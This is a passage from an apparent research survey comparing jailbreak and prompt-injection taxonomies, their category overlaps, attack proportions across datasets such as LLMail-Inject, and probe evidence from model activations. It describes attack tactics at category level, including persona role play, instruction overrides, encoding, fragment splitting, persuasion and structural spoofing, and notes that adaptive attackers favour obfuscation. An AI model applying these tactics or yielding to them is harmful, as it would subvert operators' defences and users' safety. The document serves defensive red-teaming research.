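The MLCommons taxonomy has four families of jailbreaks. Perturbation changes the wording of a request but keeps its meaning. Encoding abuse hides the request in a code or a rigid format. Overt carriers openly override the model's rules or give it a persona. Composition and ordering depends on how the parts of a prompt fit together.

Each family appears to split into two categories:

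- Perturbation divides into one-off edits by hand and reusable changes found by systematic search.
- Encoding abuse divides into character tricks and structured wrappers.
- Overt carriers divide into direct overrides and role-play or template prompts.
- Composition and ordering divides into deceptive framing and the assembly of fragments.

The table places some common tactics in three of the taxonomies, using the definitions their authors give.

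| Tactic | Giarrusso and colleagues | Maple and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a character | Impersonation and fiction | Overt carriers | Scenario framing |
| Cancelling earlier instructions | Goal conflict | Overt carriers | Instruction manipulation |
| Altering individual characters | Encoding and obfuscation | Perturbation | Obfuscation |
| Encoding the whole request | Encoding and obfuscation | Encoding abuse | Obfuscation |
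| Splitting the request into fragments | Cognitive overload | Composition and ordering | Obfuscation |
| Arguing with or pressuring the model | Persuasion | No family of its own | Social engineering |
| Escalating over several turns | Data poisoning | Out of scope | Social engineering |

All three taxonomies recognisably cover role play and obfuscation, but they group them differently. MLCommons puts role play and direct overrides in one family, while the other two keep them apart. It also splits obfuscation into two families that the others combine.

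Below that level, the categories no longer match. Splitting a request into fragments counts as overloading the model's attention in one taxonomy, as a way of composing the prompt in another, and as obfuscation in the third. All three are reasonable, since the tactic does all of these things. The scheme of Damianakis and Psounis also splits the Italian data-poisoning family. It puts gradual escalation under social engineering, but puts filling a prompt with fake examples of compliance under structural spoofing, which means making text look as if it came from a trusted source.

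Persuasion complicates the claim that the broad families are universal. HackAPrompt's list has no category for social engineering, and MLCommons has no family for it. Hawkins and colleagues had to add "ethical appeal" as a new type. Yet persuasion is common in some collections, so its absence from a taxonomy is poor evidence that attackers don't use it.

### The same name for different groups

Taxonomies can also disagree when they use the same category name. Hawkins and colleagues and Giarrusso and colleagues both have a category called privilege escalation. It accounts for 94 of the 272 pattern labels (35%) that Hawkins and colleagues count, but appears in only 7% of the Italian dialogues.

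Part of the gap comes from how the two teams define privilege escalation. Hawkins and colleagues include prompts that tell the model to act as a superior AI, while Giarrusso and colleagues treat those prompts as role play and put them under impersonation. Moving these prompts to the pretending type in the Hawkins data would cut privilege escalation from 35% to 21% and raise pretending from 57% to 71%. The remaining difference could reflect the attackers, the target models or the unit of counting, which is labels for one team and dialogues for the other.

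Pattern labels can be hard to tell apart. Hawkins and colleagues list "superior model" and "simulate jailbreaking" as separate patterns but give them the same description, so an independent rater with only that list could not reproduce the split.

### Two axes and one tree

Some taxonomies can't match one to one because they record different amounts of information. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that turns published attacks into runnable code, gives each attack two labels. The search label describes how the attacker finds the prompt, from writing it in one go to repeatedly revising it in response to the target model. The carrier label describes how the prompt packages the harmful request, such as in a story or code.

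Any kind of search can in principle produce any kind of carrier, so a tree that gives each attack only one place has to ignore either the search method or the carrier in at least some branches. Maple and colleagues mostly sort by carrier, but they place triggers found by automated search in a separate branch under perturbation. Giarrusso and colleagues put attacks that rely on such triggers in an extra category outside their seven families. Damianakis and Psounis ignore the search method.

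A made-up example shows how much this can lower an agreement score. Suppose 100 attacks consist of 25 handwritten role-play prompts, 25 handwritten encoded prompts, and 25 of each that came from automated search. One team sorts them by carrier and gets two groups of 50. Another puts all the automated attacks together and sorts only the handwritten ones by carrier, which gives groups of 50, 25 and 25. The adjusted Rand index between the two is

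$$\frac{1200-903}{2137.5-903}\approx 0.24.$$

Both teams have applied their rules correctly to the same attacks, so researchers should compare taxonomies one axis at a time. *Jailbreak Foundry*'s carrier labels could reasonably be matched with the Italian families, but its search labels have no counterpart there except the extra category for automatic attacks.

### How far the proportions differ

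Even when categories match, they account for different shares of the attacks in each dataset. The table compares three roughly equivalent categories in the Italian dialogues, the prompt-injection benchmarks, and LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by several defences. An attack can belong to more than one category.

| Category | Italian dialogues | Injection benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
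|---|---|---|---|
| Role play, fiction or another scenario | 51% | 14% | 4% |
| Persuasion or social engineering | 18% | 29% | 67% |
| Encoding or obfuscation | 10% | 5% | 69% |

The first column uses different definitions from the other two, but that is unlikely to explain a jump from 10% to 69%. The tasks were also very different. The students talked directly to a small chatbot for two hours, so asking it to play a character was an obvious thing to try. The competitors wrote emails that an assistant would read while working for someone else, and they could adjust their wording when a defence stopped them.

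The last two columns are easier to compare, because Damianakis and Psounis labelled both using the same process. Obfuscation still rises from 5% to 69%. They conclude that adaptive attackers favour methods that benchmarks neglect. The data fit this conclusion, but it rests on one competition, and the two columns also differ in setting and kind of attack. The sample pools several scenarios and levels of defence, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference came from adaptation.

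This comparison is a form of label transfer, so it shows that the shares of the six classes change, but not whether clustering the competition data from scratch would find the same classes.

Filtering by success makes little difference to the shares in the Italian dataset. Impersonation and fiction appears in 51% of all dialogues and 57% of the 185 successful ones, while encoding falls from 10% to 7%. The success rates of the seven families range only from 9.4% to 17.2%, so no family's share changes much when the failures are removed.

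### Agreement that taxonomies inherit

Most of the teams had read one another's work or the same earlier papers, so their agreement on a role-play category is weaker evidence that the category describes something real than if they had arrived at it independently.

Giarrusso and colleagues set out to consolidate existing taxonomies, and they name earlier counterparts or sources for six of their seven families. Maple and colleagues based their first draft on existing taxonomies and practitioners' knowledge. The work they reviewed includes HackAPrompt and a paper led by Olga Sorokoletova, who also co-wrote the Italian taxonomy. 0din's *Jailbreak Taxonomy*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, takes its categories from one earlier study of people who attack language models.

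Borrowing categories from earlier taxonomies is sensible when the aim is a shared vocabulary, but it means that five taxonomies with a role-play category may provide little more evidence than one. Disagreements are more informative, because a team that departs from an earlier list usually has a reason in its own data or aims.

The largest comparison so far has a related problem. Damianakis and Psounis extracted 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes. They matched 779 to at least one of their six classes and judged that the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal, so no category required a seventh class.

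This is weaker support for the six classes than it sounds, because the classes are broad and the researchers did the matching themselves. Instruction manipulation is also the default class for any injection that fits no other, which guarantees that the six cover every individual attack. A stronger test would ask outsiders to do the matching and let them reject poor fits.

Their comparison is more revealing about gaps. Of the 29 schemes they show in detail, only 8 have a category for structural spoofing, yet 76% of the LLMail-Inject templates use it. Most of those schemes could agree with one another perfectly and still miss a tactic that attackers rely on. (Many of them cover jailbreaks rather than injections, where there may be less reason to imitate a trusted source.)

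### An old taxonomy meets newer jailbreaks

In a rare check of how well an existing jailbreak taxonomy covers later prompts, Hawkins and colleagues started from a 2023 list by Liu and colleagues. It had ten patterns in three broad types: pretending, attention shifting and privilege escalation. Labelling newer prompts added five patterns, for a total of 15. Four of the new patterns fitted one of the old types, but ethical appeal did not.

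Their counts give a rough measure of coverage. The ten old patterns account for 226 of the 272 labels (83%), and the three old types account for 262 (96%). As one would expect, the types cover more because they are broader. Two of the old patterns, research experiments and translation, had no examples.

These figures probably make the old taxonomy look better than it is. The labelled prompts may include some of the 78 older jailbreaks in the combined data, and the labellers knew the old categories before they started. All 15 counts are even, which suggests that each prompt may appear twice, once as an altered copy. The team created such copies to train its classifiers. Double counting would not change the percentages, but they would be based on half as many distinct prompts.

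The same paper tests whether a detector can recognise a type of jailbreak that was absent from its training data. The researchers withheld five patterns one at a time, retrained the detector on the rest, and found that it caught between 92% (for ethical appeal) and 100% of the withheld jailbreaks.

This doesn't show that the patterns are interchangeable or that they recur. The detector only had to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, and jailbreaks of every type tend to mention rules, ethics or the company behind the model. Three of the five withheld patterns belong to privilege escalation, so each time the detector had still trained on closely related patterns. A classifier with an accuracy above 80% had assigned most of the jailbreaks to their patterns.

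### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also look for categories in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt. Differently worded prompts that trigger the same weakness might produce similar activations. In 2024, Ball and colleagues reported that the activations for jailbreak prompts clustered by jailbreak type.

Activations that group by jailbreak type would independently support a taxonomy if the groups reflected how the attacks work. But prompts of one type often share a template, so the groups could reflect the template instead. Fomin's study showed that researchers can also identify which dataset a prompt came from using its activations. To separate the effect of the tactic from that of the template, researchers would need several unrelated templates for each type, ideally from different authors, and would then check whether the activations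 still grouped by type.

More recent work suggests that attack methods differ greatly from one another. Researchers trained probes, which are classifiers that read activations, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. They used 10,800 attempts covering 35 attack methods. The probes transferred poorly to methods withheld from training.

Hawkins and colleagues' detector did well on withheld patterns, which is consistent with the probe result. The detector identified whether a prompt was a jailbreak, whereas the probes had to predict whether the jailbreak would work. Many jailbreaks may look alike and still succeed for different reasons.

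The poor transfer gives some support to taxonomies that separate attacks by mechanism, but it doesn't show that the 35 methods form seven families, or four. A more useful experiment would compare withholding a single method from training with withholding its whole family. If a family reflects a shared weakness, the probe should do clearly better when the rest of the family stays in training. Running this experiment with both the Italian and the MLCommons families would show which grouping better predicts transfer.

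In the experiments with 35 methods, non-linear probes gave researchers more reliable control over the model's behaviour than linear ones. If the features behind jailbreak success are non-linear, an algorithm such as k-means could miss real groups because it draws straight boundaries between clusters.

### Datasets for a proper test

Researchers could run the missing test on public data. Several pairs look promising, though all of them need some cleaning first.

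| Pair | Why it would be useful | What needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| The two phases of LLMail-Inject | A second round of one competition | Near-copies, and teams that entered both phases |
| Italian dialogues and Scale AI's multi-turn jailbreaks | Different attackers, target models and languages | Language differences and small numbers |
| Community prompts and public chat logs | People had different reasons for writing them | Templates that users copied from the communities |
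| Injection benchmarks, leaving one out at a time | One format, with the source of every record | Templates that several benchmarks share |

LLMail-Inject is the easiest place to start. Researchers could find clusters in the first phase, freeze their settings, and test the clusters on the second phase. Damianakis and Psounis labelled only first-phase attacks, so their labels would not have influenced the second phase. They also kept the competition separate from the benchmarks because its near-duplicates would have dominated the counts. A team running the test would have to group those near-duplicates first. The result would apply to prompt injections against one kind of assistant and would show little about chatbot jailbreaks.

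For jailbreaks, the best datasets to compare are probably the Italian dialogues and Scale AI's collection. People wrote both, and both include multi-turn conversations and technique labels. An embedding model might separate the two by language, so researchers could first use one fixed model, with no list of existing categories, to describe each tactic in English, and then cluster the descriptions. They should also compare only successful jailbreaks. The Italian data has just 185 of these, including 13 that used encoding and 11 that used privilege escalation, so failing to find those two clusters would be very weak evidence that they don't recur.

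Many people wrote the community prompts, which is an advantage. Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that had created at least one jailbreak, so no single person is likely to dominate. But they took some of their prompts from JailbreakChat, which also supplied many of the prompts in the dataset by Piet and colleagues. When Piet and colleagues combined JailbreakChat with another public collection, they had to match the first 150 characters of each prompt to find shared templates. Treating these collections as independent would count copied prompts as evidence that categories recur.

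The 13 injection benchmarks also overlap. They list 5,222 templates in total, but only 4,663 are distinct. TaskTracker and SEP probably account for most of the repeats, so a researcher who found clusters in one and confirmed them in the other would largely be testing on the same data.

Other pairs overlap too little to compare. *Talk Is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Shvets and colleagues, 2026) placed six benchmarks on a grid of four targets by six techniques. The three main ones, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, had no cell in common and together covered at most a quarter of the grid. If clusters from HarmBench failed to appear in AgentDojo, the most likely reason would be that AgentDojo tests something else.

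The MLCommons benchmark can't currently be used in a paired comparison because Maple and colleagues withhold the attack prompts and the methods that produce them. They want to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from training against the test. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can get controlled access. The taxonomy is public, so anyone can apply it to their own attacks.

Even with access, the benchmark wouldn't be a good validation set for clusters, because a clustering algorithm would probably just recover its 12 attacks, which can cover at most 12 of the 17 end categories. The benchmark would be more useful for testing the labels, because auditors could compare outsiders' classifications of the attacks with the categories MLCommons assigned.
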